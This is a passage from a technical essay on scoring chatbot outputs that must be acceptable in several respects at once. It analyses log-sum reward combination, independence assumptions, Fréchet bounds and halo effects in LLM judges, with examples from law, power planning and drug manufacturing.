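If the verdicts are independent, the balanced output is acceptable in every respect 81% of the time and the lopsided one about 45% of the time. Training at γ = 1 favours the balanced output by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.8. At γ = 0.1, it favours the balanced output by the tenth power of that ratio, almost 400.

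Adding log-odds is the right way to combine independent evidence about a single claim. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out that Bayes' rule in log-odds form does this, whereas the chance of two events both happening calls for an AND operation. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each of two independent pieces of evidence would alone raise its probability to 0.9. Together they raise its odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. But an output's helpfulness is not evidence that it is harmless, so a sum that treats the two scores this way makes both outputs look nearly perfect.

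The two rules also weight improvements differently. For the lopsided output, the slope of the log-sigmoid is 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness, so an extra point of helpfulness raises u about 55 times as much as an extra point of harmlessness. Under the plain sum, an extra point on either score raises the total by the same amount.

### Weights and exponents as repeated juries

Developers often care more about one property than another, and the obvious way to express this is to weight the terms of the sum. Wang and colleagues adjust the references instead because, they write, weighting "doesn't have a clear motivation or interpretation". But whole-number weights do have a natural interpretation, which their paper doesn't give.

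A jury gives one yes-or-no verdict on one property of an output and accepts with probability p. If k fresh juries judge the same output independently, they all accept with probability pᵏ, which has logarithm k · log p. With a weight of 3 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, the weighted sum of log-scores is therefore the log-probability that three harmlessness juries and one helpfulness jury all accept.

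In training, the KL penalty's exponent, 1/γ, multiplies every weight, so each property's exponent is its weight divided by γ. At γ = 0.2, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give exponents of 3 and 2, equivalent to three juries on one property and two on the other. At γ = 1, the exponents are 0.6 and 0.4, which don't correspond to any number of juries. The value of γ makes no difference to best-of-k selection, because multiplying all the weights by 5 doesn't change the order of the outputs.

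This reading helps in choosing a weight. With equal weights the balanced output beats the lopsided one by 1.8 to 1. Each added harmlessness jury multiplies that ratio by 0.9/0.99, or 0.91, and the lopsided output takes the lead once there are eight:

0.9⁸ × 0.9 = 0.387 against 0.99⁸ × 0.45 = 0.415

A developer should prefer the lopsided output if they want eight people in a row to find an output harmless but need only one person to find it helpful. If they find that ranking absurd, they have set the weight on harmlessness too high.

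For the probabilities to multiply, each judgment must come from a new, randomly picked juror. Suppose 90% of people always accept an output and 10% always reject it. The probability that three randomly picked people all accept it is about 0.73, but the probability that one randomly picked person accepts it all three times is 0.9. Repeated samples from one language-model judge may behave more like repeated answers from one person.

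The power also has to apply to each output before averaging. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, reports how often k attempts at a task would all succeed, and notes that this reading requires attempts to be independent and identically distributed for a given task. One model scored 44% for two attempts and 32% for eight. It succeeded all eight times on eight of the 25 tasks and never on five others, so its average success rate is a poor guide to long streaks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, 44% for two attempts would imply a success rate of 66% on each attempt, and only about 4% for eight in a row.

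### The chance for one output and the success rate of a policy

The log-sum total describes a single output. Developers also want to know how often a policy's outputs are acceptable in every respect, which is the average of the joint probability p over those outputs. Training on the log-sum rule raises the average of log p, which can rise even while the average of p falls.

For example, one policy might write only outputs with a joint probability of 0.5, while another writes outputs with a joint probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half.

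| Policy | Average of log p | Average of p |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.05 | −1.50 | 0.52 |

The mixed policy succeeds slightly more often but has a much lower average logarithm. Exponentiating the average logarithms gives 0.5 for the steady policy and 0.22 for the mixed one. These are geometric means, which small values pull down sharply. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p is at most the logarithm of the average of p, and the two are equal only if every output has the same probability. If even one in a million of a policy's outputs has p = 0, its average logarithm is minus infinity, though its success rate hardly changes.

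A rise in the average combined score doesn't prove that more outputs pass. A developer can estimate the success rate by exponentiating each output's total before averaging.

The KL penalty connects the two quantities. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives an identity that fits the present case if the reward is the joint probability and γ = 1. For any policy π,

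average of log p under π − KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(success rate of π₀) − KL(π ‖ π*)

where π* is the base policy conditional on joint acceptability. The best possible value of the training objective is therefore the logarithm of the *base policy's* success rate. If 30% of the base policy's outputs are jointly acceptable, the objective cannot exceed −1.20, and it reaches that value only when π equals π*. The trained policy's own success rate will normally be higher than 30%, but the objective doesn't report it.

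Some training methods take the logarithm after averaging over outputs. For tasks where a checker can determine whether each output succeeded, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the logarithm of q, the policy's success rate on each prompt. A prompt on which half the outputs succeed contributes log 0.5, whereas averaging the logarithms of the separate outcomes would give minus infinity. The logarithm still favours hard prompts because, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it multiplies each success's contribution to the gradient by 1/q. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the objective as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning on success or failure, which uses no logarithm, the second improvement increases the objective fifty times as much as the first.

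A developer who needs a guaranteed success rate may do better to require that rate directly. Low and colleagues use the summed logarithms to judge individual runs, but they require at least 90% of the policy's runs to be acceptable. This is a condition on the average of p, and a policy with an occasional disastrous run could meet it even though that run would greatly lower the average of log p.

### Passing each test and passing all of them

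If an output has a 0.95 chance of being acceptable on each of ten properties, and the verdicts are independent, its chance of being acceptable on all ten is only 0.60. With twenty such properties, it is 0.36.

Small errors in the separate probabilities grow in the same way. In one check, Harada and colleagues gave a model five instructions per task. It followed all five 57% of the time according to programs that checked the output, but 82% of the time according to GPT-4o acting as judge. If the verdicts were independent and the instructions equally hard, those figures would correspond to 0.90 and 0.96 on each instruction. Overestimating each instruction by about six points would therefore be enough to overestimate the whole set by 24.

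Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but also believes that at least one is false, because the author's earlier books contained mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief is rational on its own but the whole set is not. He admits this may be unwelcome, since the author would then have to give something up.

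The author's position is consistent in terms of probability. If a book makes 200 independent claims, each with a 0.99 chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.13. The author can be confident of every claim and fairly confident that the book contains an error. A contradiction arises only under the rule that anyone who may believe A and may believe B may also believe "A and B". *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) calls this rule unreliable for uncertain inference and partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" one. Log-probabilities measure the loss. Each claim lowers the natural log of the probability that all are true by about 0.01, and 200 claims lower it by 2.01.

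In law, the same arithmetic can determine who wins. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1977 that a plaintiff who proves each of two independent elements to a probability of 0.7 has proved the whole claim to only 0.49. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives a case with three elements, breach of duty, causation and damages. If each has a probability of 0.6 and they are treated as independent, the probability of all three is 0.216. The plaintiff then wins if the jury applies the standard to each element separately, but loses if the jury applies it to the whole claim.

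The statistician Philip Dawid replied in 1987 that the difficulty disappears if courts measure the *support* that evidence gives a claim, meaning how much it raises the odds, instead of the resulting probability. Suppose two independent claims each start at 0.5 and the evidence raises each to 0.7. The odds of each claim rise by a factor of 2.3, and the odds of the conjunction, which goes from 0.25 to 0.49, rise by a factor of 2.9. The conjunction therefore has more support than either claim, although it is less probable. Rafal Urbaniak has shown that this does not always hold. If the evidence raises one claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other only from 0.5 to 0.55, the odds of the first rise by a factor of 9 and those of the conjunction by a factor of only 2.9. A person reading a chatbot's answer wants to know whether it is good, so the amount by which the scores raised its odds is of little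 use to them.

Edward Cheng's solution is to compare the plaintiff's full story with each alternative separately, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. If two independent elements each have probability 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49. Each story with exactly one true element has probability 0.21, and the story with neither true has 0.09, so the plaintiff's story is the most likely of the four. Urbaniak objects that the defendant only needs at least one element to fail, which has probability 0.51. Urbaniak's comparison seems the right one for an output that must be good in every respect, because failing on any one property is enough to make the output fail.

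Schwartz and Sober think the paradox rests on a mistaken reading of the rules. The law can treat proof of each element as necessary for winning without treating it as sufficient, and they argue that most American jury instructions do so. The plaintiff must then also prove the whole claim, which removes the contradiction. They add that the elements of a real claim usually depend on each other, which can make their joint probability higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

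Their answer suits the log-sum rule best. The rule applies to the whole claim, so a probability above 0.5 on each property is necessary for a joint probability above 0.5 but not sufficient. Ranking outputs requires no threshold, so the paradox doesn't arise there. It does arise if a developer releases every output that passes a separate check on each property. If two checks each require a probability above 0.5, an output that scores 0.51 on both passes with a joint probability of 0.26.

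### How high to set each reference

The more properties an output must satisfy, the lower each reference must be for the model to have a fair chance of passing. The table's middle columns give the probability an output needs on each property to have an even chance of joint acceptability, and how many points its reward score must then exceed each reference. The last column shows where to set the references so that 15% of the base policy's outputs score above all of them, the same share that scores above a single reference at the 85th percentile. This calculation assumes that an output's rank on one property is unrelated to its rank on the others.

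| Properties | Needed on each for a joint 0.5 | Points above each reference | Percentile for each reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 85th |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 61st |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 47th |
| 5 | 0.87 | 1.91 | 32nd |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.63 | 17th |

If the properties conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do, the percentiles would have to be lower still. Wang and colleagues lowered their references when they combined these two properties, using the median for both in best-of-k selection and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in training. They reasoned that pursuing two goals at once is harder, so the scores are less likely to reach the flat part of the curve too early.

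References that are far too high cause a less obvious problem. The rule stops working as an AND, because every output then lies on the straight part of each curve, where the sum of log-probabilities turns back into the plain sum of log-odds. If both references rise by 5 points, the balanced output's advantage over the lopsided one shrinks from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5. If they rise by 8 points, it shrinks to 1.03, and strength on harmlessness again makes up almost fully for weakness on helpfulness.

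Unequal references also act as a kind of weight. Lowering the reference for one property leaves less to gain on it, so training concentrates on the other. Wang and colleagues recommend this in place of explicit weights, but the two adjustments are not equivalent. With a weight of 3 on harmlessness, the score measures the chance that three independent juries would all find the output harmless by the original standard, while a higher harmlessness reference holds a single jury to a stricter standard.

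Low references make joint acceptability easy to reach, but also a weaker sign of quality. With ten references at the 17th percentile, an output is jointly acceptable if it avoids the worst sixth on every property.

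## How far the product can be from the true joint probability

In the earlier example of ten judges, nine accepted the output on each property, so either eight or nine accepted it on both. Separate probabilities rarely determine the joint probability exactly, but they always restrict it to a range, and that range limits how far the product can be from the true value.

### The range that separate probabilities allow

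For properties with separate probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the joint probability must satisfy

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min pᵢ

These are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, though they were already implicit in George Boole's 1854 work on logic.

The upper bound holds because an output that is acceptable on every property must be acceptable on the one least likely to be satisfied. The lower bound holds because an output that is not acceptable on every property fails on at least one. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, because the sum counts overlapping failures more than once.

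Both bounds are reachable. With 100 judges numbered from 1 to 100, if the rejections on every property start from judge 1, everyone who rejects anything also rejects the weakest property, which gives the upper bound. If there are fewer than 100 rejections in total and each property's rejections start with the judge after the previous property's last one, no judge rejects twice, which gives the lower bound. If there are 100 or more, they can cover every judge, so the joint probability can be 0.

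| Separate probabilities | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Two at 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9801 | 0.99 |
| Ten at 0.77 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ten at 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

When the separate probabilities are high, the product is close to the bottom of the range of possible joint probabilities, so it can be much too low but only slightly too high. With ten properties at 0.95, it can overstate the joint probability by up to 0.10 and understate it by up to 0.35. The row for 0.77 is close to the worst case for ten properties. The product is 0.07, but if the judges who reject the output on one property reject it on all ten, the true joint probability is 0.77.

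### When the product is safe

Write s for the sum of the failure probabilities. The true joint probability is at least 1 − s. So is the product, because it is the joint probability in one possible case, that of independence. Both therefore lie between 1 − s and 1, and they can't differ by more than s. If ten properties each have a failure probability of 0.001, the product is within 0.01 of the truth whatever the dependence. It is even less likely to mislead by being too high, because it can exceed the truth by at most s²/2, here 0.00005. (The product is at most e^(−s), which is at most 1 − s + s²/2.)

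A developer can guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.95 on ten properties, without assuming independence, by requiring a probability of at least 0.995 on each. Assuming independence would lower the requirement only slightly, to about 0.9949.

An error that is small in absolute terms can still be large relative to the failure rate. If each of ten properties has a probability of 0.999, the true chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.01. A light KL penalty magnifies such differences. At an exponent of 49, the largest in the helpfulness runs of Wang and colleagues, an output with a true joint probability of 0.999 should get about 1.6 times the weight that the product gives it.

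Many outputs are far outside this safe region. When both references are at the median, as in Wang and colleagues' best-of-k runs, an output of median quality on both properties has a probability of 0.5 on each and a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The *relative* error can be even larger on hard prompts. If each property has a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.01, but the true joint probability could be 0.1. The log-sum rule works with ratios, so this tenfold error matters even though both numbers are small.

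The ranking can be certain even when the range is wide. The balanced output from the earlier example (0.9 and 0.9) has a joint probability between 0.80 and 0.90, the lopsided one (0.45 and 0.99) between 0.44 and 0.45, and the curt refusal (0.1 and 0.999) between 0.099 and 0.1. These ranges don't overlap, so whatever the dependence, the log-sum rule orders the three correctly and the plain sum of log-odds wrongly puts the refusal first.

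Other pairs of outputs are harder to rank. An output with a probability of 0.7 for each property has a product of 0.49, but its true joint probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70. An output with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 has a product of 0.52 and a true joint probability between 0.50 and 0.55. The log-sum rule ranks the second output higher, but the separate probabilities don't determine which is more likely to have both properties.

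### What a correlation adds

With two properties, one more number settles the matter. Count each verdict as 1 for acceptable and 0 for not, and let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts across judges, for a fixed output. The average of the two verdicts multiplied together is the joint probability, so their covariance is P(both) − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives ρ. Rearranging,

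P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If the verdicts on the output at 0.7 on both properties have a correlation of 0.3, its joint probability is 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.553. This is just above 0.55, the highest joint probability possible for the output at 0.55 and 0.95. So a modest correlation in the verdicts on the first output is enough to make the log-sum rule rank this pair wrongly.

A developer can't estimate one correlation and use it in the formula for every output. Verdicts with very different probabilities can't be strongly correlated, because there are too few rejections on one property to match those on the other. For the lopsided output, ρ must lie between −0.11 and 0.09. With three or more properties, the correlations between pairs don't determine the joint probability, as the earlier example of two coin flips and a third verdict shows.

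### Errors that cancel

Independence is sufficient for the log-sum rule to rank outputs correctly, but it isn't necessary. Let c(y) be the true joint probability of output y divided by the product of its separate probabilities. Then

log P(all | y) = Σ log pᵢ(y) + log c(y)

If c is the same for every output to a given prompt, the last term is a constant and affects neither best-of-k selection nor KL-penalised training, even if the constant differs between prompts.

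Suppose one output for a difficult prompt has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 of being acceptable in each of two respects, and another has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The products are 0.12 and 0.06. If the true joint probabilities are 0.18 and 0.09, then c is 1.5 for both outputs, and the first is twice as likely to be jointly acceptable by either calculation. Wang and colleagues' result therefore holds under a weaker assumption than the one they state. But exponentiating the sum of log-scores gives 0.12 for the first output when the true probability is 0.18, so a developer couldn't use the sum to estimate a success rate or set a threshold for release.

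As the probabilities approach 1, c can't stay constant unless it is close to 1. The joint probability can't exceed the smallest separate probability, so if two properties each have probability p, c is at most 1/p. A c of 1.5 is therefore impossible once both probabilities exceed 0.67. The lower bound also rules out small values, and a c of 0.5 is impossible once both probabilities exceed 0.59. As all the probabilities approach 1, the two bounds force c towards 1. So if a prompt has even one output that is almost certain to be acceptable on every property, c can be the same for all the prompt's outputs only if it is about 1, in which case the products are already close to the true joint probabilities.

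A constant correlation doesn't give a constant ratio. The next table uses ρ = 0.5 throughout.

| Separate probabilities | Product | True joint probability | Ratio c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 2.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.50 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.595 | 1.21 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 1.06 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 1.005 |

The product puts the rows in the right order, so best-of-k selection among these outputs would be unaffected. Training, however, would favour the better outputs too strongly. At γ = 1, it would favour the output at 0.9 over the one at 0.3 by 9 to 1, although the true joint probabilities differ by a factor of only 4.4. With negative correlation, it would favour the better outputs too weakly.

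Best-of-k doesn't even need a constant ratio. It works as long as the true joint probability rises whenever the product does. If the joint probability is a fixed power of the product, training also gives the correct result, but for a different penalty strength. For example, if a developer listed every property twice and the properties were independent, the product would be the square of the true joint probability for every output, which has the same effect as halving γ.

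### The same property listed twice

The error is larger when a list names the same property twice. If a list contains both "helpful" and "useful", and judges treat the words as synonyms, an output that passes one passes the other. If the probability of passing each is p, the probability of passing both is also p, but the product contains p².

| Output | Helpful | Harmless | Product | Product with "useful" added |
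|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Adding the synonym reverses the ranking, although the outputs and the standard they must meet haven't changed. It affects the score in the same way as giving helpfulness a weight of 2, but a developer who adds a synonym may not realize this. More copies increase the error. Five copies of a property at 0.8 multiply to 0.33.

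Near-duplicate criteria, such as "accurate" and "free of invented quotations", fall between independent criteria and exact duplicates. If an output has a 0.8 probability of meeting each criterion and the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that it meets both is 0.72. The product is 0.64, and the joint probability for exact duplicates would be 0.80.

Duplicates also appear in specifications that experts have written carefully. Lecture slides by Buyske (2017) describe a spray-drying process for an inhaled drug, with five requirements for the powder. Two of them, a compressibility index below 15 and a Hausner ratio below 1.18, concern how well the powder flows. Both are calculated from the powder's density when poured (bulk) and after tapping (tapped). The index is 100 × (1 − bulk/tapped), and the ratio is tapped/bulk. If the index is below 15, bulk/tapped is above 0.85 and the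 Hausner ratio is below 1/0.85, or about 1.176, so any powder that meets the first requirement also meets the second. If a powder had a 0.95 chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting both would be 0.95, but multiplying would give about 0.90.

Deleting one of two exact duplicates, or giving each a weight of one half, corrects the double counting. Partial overlap has no equally simple fix, because the right weight depends on the correlation, which can differ from output to output.

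### Joint chance constraints

Operations researchers met the same problem decades ago. A chance constraint requires a condition, such as a power station meeting uncertain demand, to hold with at least a given probability. A joint chance constraint requires several conditions to hold at once with at least that probability.

Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied the case where the limits in the conditions are random, as demand is. If the limits are independent, the joint probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum with one term per condition, which is the form of the log-sum rule. Miller and Wagner took the logarithm because most methods for solving such problems needed the constraint to be concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere. The joint probability itself often isn't concave, but its logarithm is for an important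 class of problems. The log-sigmoid is also concave, since its slope falls steadily from 1 to 0.

Dependent constraints were harder to handle. *On Chance Constrained Programming Problems with Joint Constraints* (1973) found that concavity holds for most independent distributions of practical importance, but noted a lack of efficient numerical methods for the multivariate normal case. *Chance-Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1974) extended the theory to dependent limits, but *A joint chance-constrained programming model with row dependence* (1994) still described independence between constraints as a typical requirement.

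The clearest example of the assumption's financial cost is a planning problem for Japanese power stations. Shiina (1999), in *Numerical Solution Technique for Joint Chance-Constrained Programming Problem*, divided the day into four six-hour periods and looked for the cheapest set of plants that would cover demand in all four with a given probability. The errors in the demand forecasts were strongly correlated, with coefficients close to 1, so if demand exceeded the forecast in the morning, it probably did in the evening too. Shiina solved the problem once with these correlations and once without them. Costs in the table are relative to a plan with no reliability requirement.

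| Required reliability | Cost with correlation | Cost assuming independence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.010 | 1.083 | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.067 | 1.140 | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.176 | 1.236 | 5.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.233 | 1.288 | 4.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.350 | 1.396 | 3.4% |

Assuming independence made the planner buy capacity that the target didn't require. The plan with no reliability requirement shows how far off the probability was. It held no reserve and matched average demand in each period, so it had an even chance of meeting demand in any one period. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, for the whole day. But with the correlations included, requiring a reliability of 0.3 added nothing to the cost, so the true probability must have been at least about 0.3.

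The excess requirement shrinks as the target rises, but more slowly than one might expect from the small-failure argument. If four conditions always hold or fail together, a joint probability of 0.99 needs 0.99 on each, while the product rule requires 0.9975. These probabilities are less than one percentage point apart, but so far out in the tail, going from 0.99 to 0.9975 takes a lot of extra capacity. Similarly, for reward scores, the product rule requires 1.4 more points of log-odds on each property than necessary at a joint target of 0.99, compared with 1.7 at a target of 0.5. A developer who sets a strict release threshold could therefore reject many good outputs, even though the error in the probability is tiny.

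Engineers still often estimate the chance of meeting every constraint by multiplying the chances of meeting each one. *Good Enough is Better* (2025) scores candidate alloys this way, assuming the constraints are independent for a given design. *ART* (2019), a tool for choosing experiments in synthetic biology, does the same for several target measurements and names the independence assumption as a limitation to address later. In *Coupling and selecting constraints in Bayesian optimization under uncertainties* (2022), Pelamatti, Le Riche and colleagues call the assumption potentially "overly simplistic", because constraints often depend on the same physics. For example, a beam's largest displacement is correlated with its internal stress, and an item's manufacturing cost tends to conflict with its quality. Their method models the constraints together, which also lets a test of one constraint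 improve the predictions for the others, as separate models can't.

### The chance that a batch meets every specification

Drug manufacturers face a problem closer to judging chatbot outputs, since a batch has to pass every quality test. International guidelines ask them to identify a "design space", a set of operating conditions that gives assurance of quality. A traditional method predicts the average result of each test and keeps the conditions under which every average meets its specification. Buyske points out that the chance of meeting all the specifications is at best 50% at the edge of such a region.

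In 2004, the statistician John Peterson proposed directly calculating the chance that a batch passes every test. His method fits one statistical model to all the test results together, including the correlations between their errors. It then simulates many future batches under given conditions and calculates the share that pass every test. The simulations also vary the model's parameters, because a small experiment leaves them uncertain. An earlier method by Chiao and Hamada included the correlations but not this uncertainty.

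Peterson describes a drug ingredient with four specifications, one for purity and three for different kinds of contaminant, in *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2010). Even under the best conditions, the chance of meeting all four was only about 60–70%. A later analysis suggested that a larger experiment and a 30% reduction in process variation could raise that chance to 95% or more.

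*A Bayesian Design Space for analytical methods* (Lebrun, Boulanger and colleagues, 2012) applied the approach to a laboratory test that separates three compounds, each shown as a peak on a chart. The test had to finish within six minutes, the peaks had to be clear of each other, and their resolution, which compares the distance between peaks with their widths, had to be at least 1.5. The last two requirements overlap heavily. Under one set of conditions, 98.7% of simulations met both of the first two requirements, 85% met both of the last two, and about 85% met all three.

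Lebrun and colleagues warn that ignoring the correlations would increase the risk of a wrong decision. Judging by their figures, the error would have been small here. The first two requirements each held at least 98.7% of the time, so nearly all the failures came from resolution, and the product of the three separate probabilities must lie between about 0.83 and 0.85. But they had set the minimum acceptable probability at 0.85, so even an error of 0.02 could have excluded these conditions.

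## Whether judgements of different properties are independent in practice

For chatbot outputs, the product's error depends on how strongly verdicts on different properties correlate for a fixed output. Direct measurements of this correlation are hard to find. There is plenty of indirect evidence, mostly from language models that grade text against written criteria, but much of it measures something slightly different.

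### What would count as evidence

Wang and colleagues' assumption concerns one prompt and one output. A researcher could test it by asking many judges to assess the same output on both properties and counting how many give two favourable verdicts. If 80 of 100 judges find the output helpful enough and 70 find it harmless enough, about 56 would be expected to find it both under independence. A count of 66 would be strong evidence against independence.

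Two randomly chosen judges per output are enough if there are many outputs. For each output, take the difference between the two judges' verdicts on helpfulness, take the difference between their verdicts on harmlessness, and multiply the two. The output's own quality cancels out of each difference, and half the average of these products estimates the average covariance within outputs. (Positive dependence on some outputs could still hide negative dependence on others.)

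Most published correlations instead compare scores across outputs. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded the reports of AI research agents on five criteria and found that every pair of criteria was positively correlated. The weakest correlation, between correct facts and usable format, was 0.45. The paper concludes that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying factors. This is a fair concern about the rubric, but it isn't evidence against the log-sum rule, which needs independence only within each output. If good reports tend to be good on everything, scores will be correlated across reports even when the judgements are independent within each report.

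Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make the stronger assumption that verdicts on different criteria are independent given a single number for the output's overall quality. Two outputs of equal overall quality can have different strengths, so this could fail even if Wang and colleagues' assumption held. In one test, Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict on an output from the verdicts on its other criteria. Given one output that met a criterion and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 65.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the judge gave only one verdict per output and criterion, so it's unclear how much of this predictability came from the outputs' real quality and how much from the judge's general impression of them.

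### Where dependence comes from

The best-known source of dependence is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects every separate rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) says that the advice to judge criteria one at a time comes from research on human raters going back to Edward Thorndike in 1920.

Judges can also differ in taste. Suppose half of them like thorough answers and accept a long answer with probability 0.9 on each of helpfulness and clarity, while the other half accept it with probability 0.5 on each. Within each group, the two verdicts are independent. The average probability for each property is 0.7, which gives a product of 0.49, but a randomly chosen judge accepts the answer on both properties with probability 0.53.

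The reference response can also make judgements of different properties dependent. If each judge compares the output with a newly drawn reference and uses it for both properties, a weak reference makes both verdicts more likely to be favourable. Wang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the reference score for each prompt and property. Judges may still disagree about a fixed reference, however. A judge who finds "I can't answer that" irritating may prefer almost any output to it on every property.

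Another source of dependence is the way developers question the judge. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which language models judged the same response twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a single call. On medical conversations, the two methods produced identical sets of verdicts from Qwen3-32B only 36% of the time. Repeated runs of the same call agreed at least 98% of the time, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. Nor did the marks always shift in the same direction, as they would in a halo effect. When a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, scored one answer on all the criteria together, its mark for comprehension rose from 3 to 4 and its mark for factuality fell from 3 to 2.

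These experiments hold the output fixed, as a test of the assumption should. But they show that a verdict depends on which other questions the judge is answering, not that two verdicts vary together. If a judge gives the same answer 98% of the time, its repeated verdicts vary so little that they are almost certain to be nearly independent, and knowing this tells us almost nothing useful. It matters more whether a judge that is wrong about one property of an output tends to be wrong about the others too.

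### Halo in essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most careful study of halo in language-model judges. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies, three times each, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that gives each essay an overall level, each judge a severity and each competency a difficulty. The residuals are the parts of the marks that these don't explain. If there is a halo effect, a judge who gives an essay a higher mark than expected on one competency should also give it higher marks than expected on the others. The average correlation between residuals on different competencies was 0.264. Across judges, the correlation ranged from 0.15 for two of the Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova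 2 Lite.

Whether this is worse than human halo is unclear. The planned comparison was between the models' scores on the Brazilian essays and trained raters' scores on some of the English ones. The human average was 0.148, and the models' figure was higher by slightly more than the planned margin of 0.10. But when Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters, the result reversed.

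| English essay set | Language models, median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures are much higher here than in the first comparison, although the raters and their marks are the same. The only change is that Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to humans and language models together. Because the measure depends so much on how the model is fitted, it can't show whether humans or language models have more halo, and Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Sunkavalli also admits that the second check was run only after the result of the first was known, and that a result in the other direction might not have prompted it.

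The residual correlation is closer to the quantity the log-sum rule depends on than the raw correlation, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for these judges, because it removes each essay's overall level. But it doesn't remove the essay's particular strengths and weaknesses, so if two competencies both reward a clear argument, their residuals will be correlated even for a judge with no halo effect. The measure also compares marks on a scale across many essays, whereas the assumption concerns yes-or-no verdicts on one essay. If such verdicts also had a correlation of 0.26, two properties that each had a 0.8 chance of holding would hold together about 68% of the time, instead of the 64% expected under independence.

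Each judge scored each essay three times, so the correlation between scores for different properties could be calculated within essays, but Sunkavalli doesn't report it. It would capture only the randomness of a single model's sampling, much of which came from the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. At temperature zero, one judge gave identical scores every time.

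The judges differed far more in severity than in how well they ranked the essays. Their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks for the same essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. With a fixed pass mark, such differences would make passes on different properties correlated, since a lenient judge tends to pass an essay on every property. Comparisons with a reference should largely prevent this, because a harsh judge marks down the reference too.

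Sunkavalli also tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call reduces the halo. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 essays this way. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less.

Separate calls stop one mark from influencing the next and make the random part of one judge's marks independent for a given essay. The remaining 0.16 therefore most likely comes from the essays. Some of it may be real overlap between the competencies, and some may be a bias that every call repeats, for example if fluent prose earns extra marks for argument as well as for grammar. Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness could share a bias in the same way.

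Even if a developer carefully scores each property separately, the people whose judgements the scores should predict may not judge the properties independently. A user who dislikes an answer may still rate it low on every property.

### Criteria that presuppose other criteria

Some criteria make sense only if another is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that earns credit for its use of evidence even though its facts are wrong. Similarly, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply mainly when the answer gives medical advice. A plain weighted sum counts the credit and the penalty regardless.

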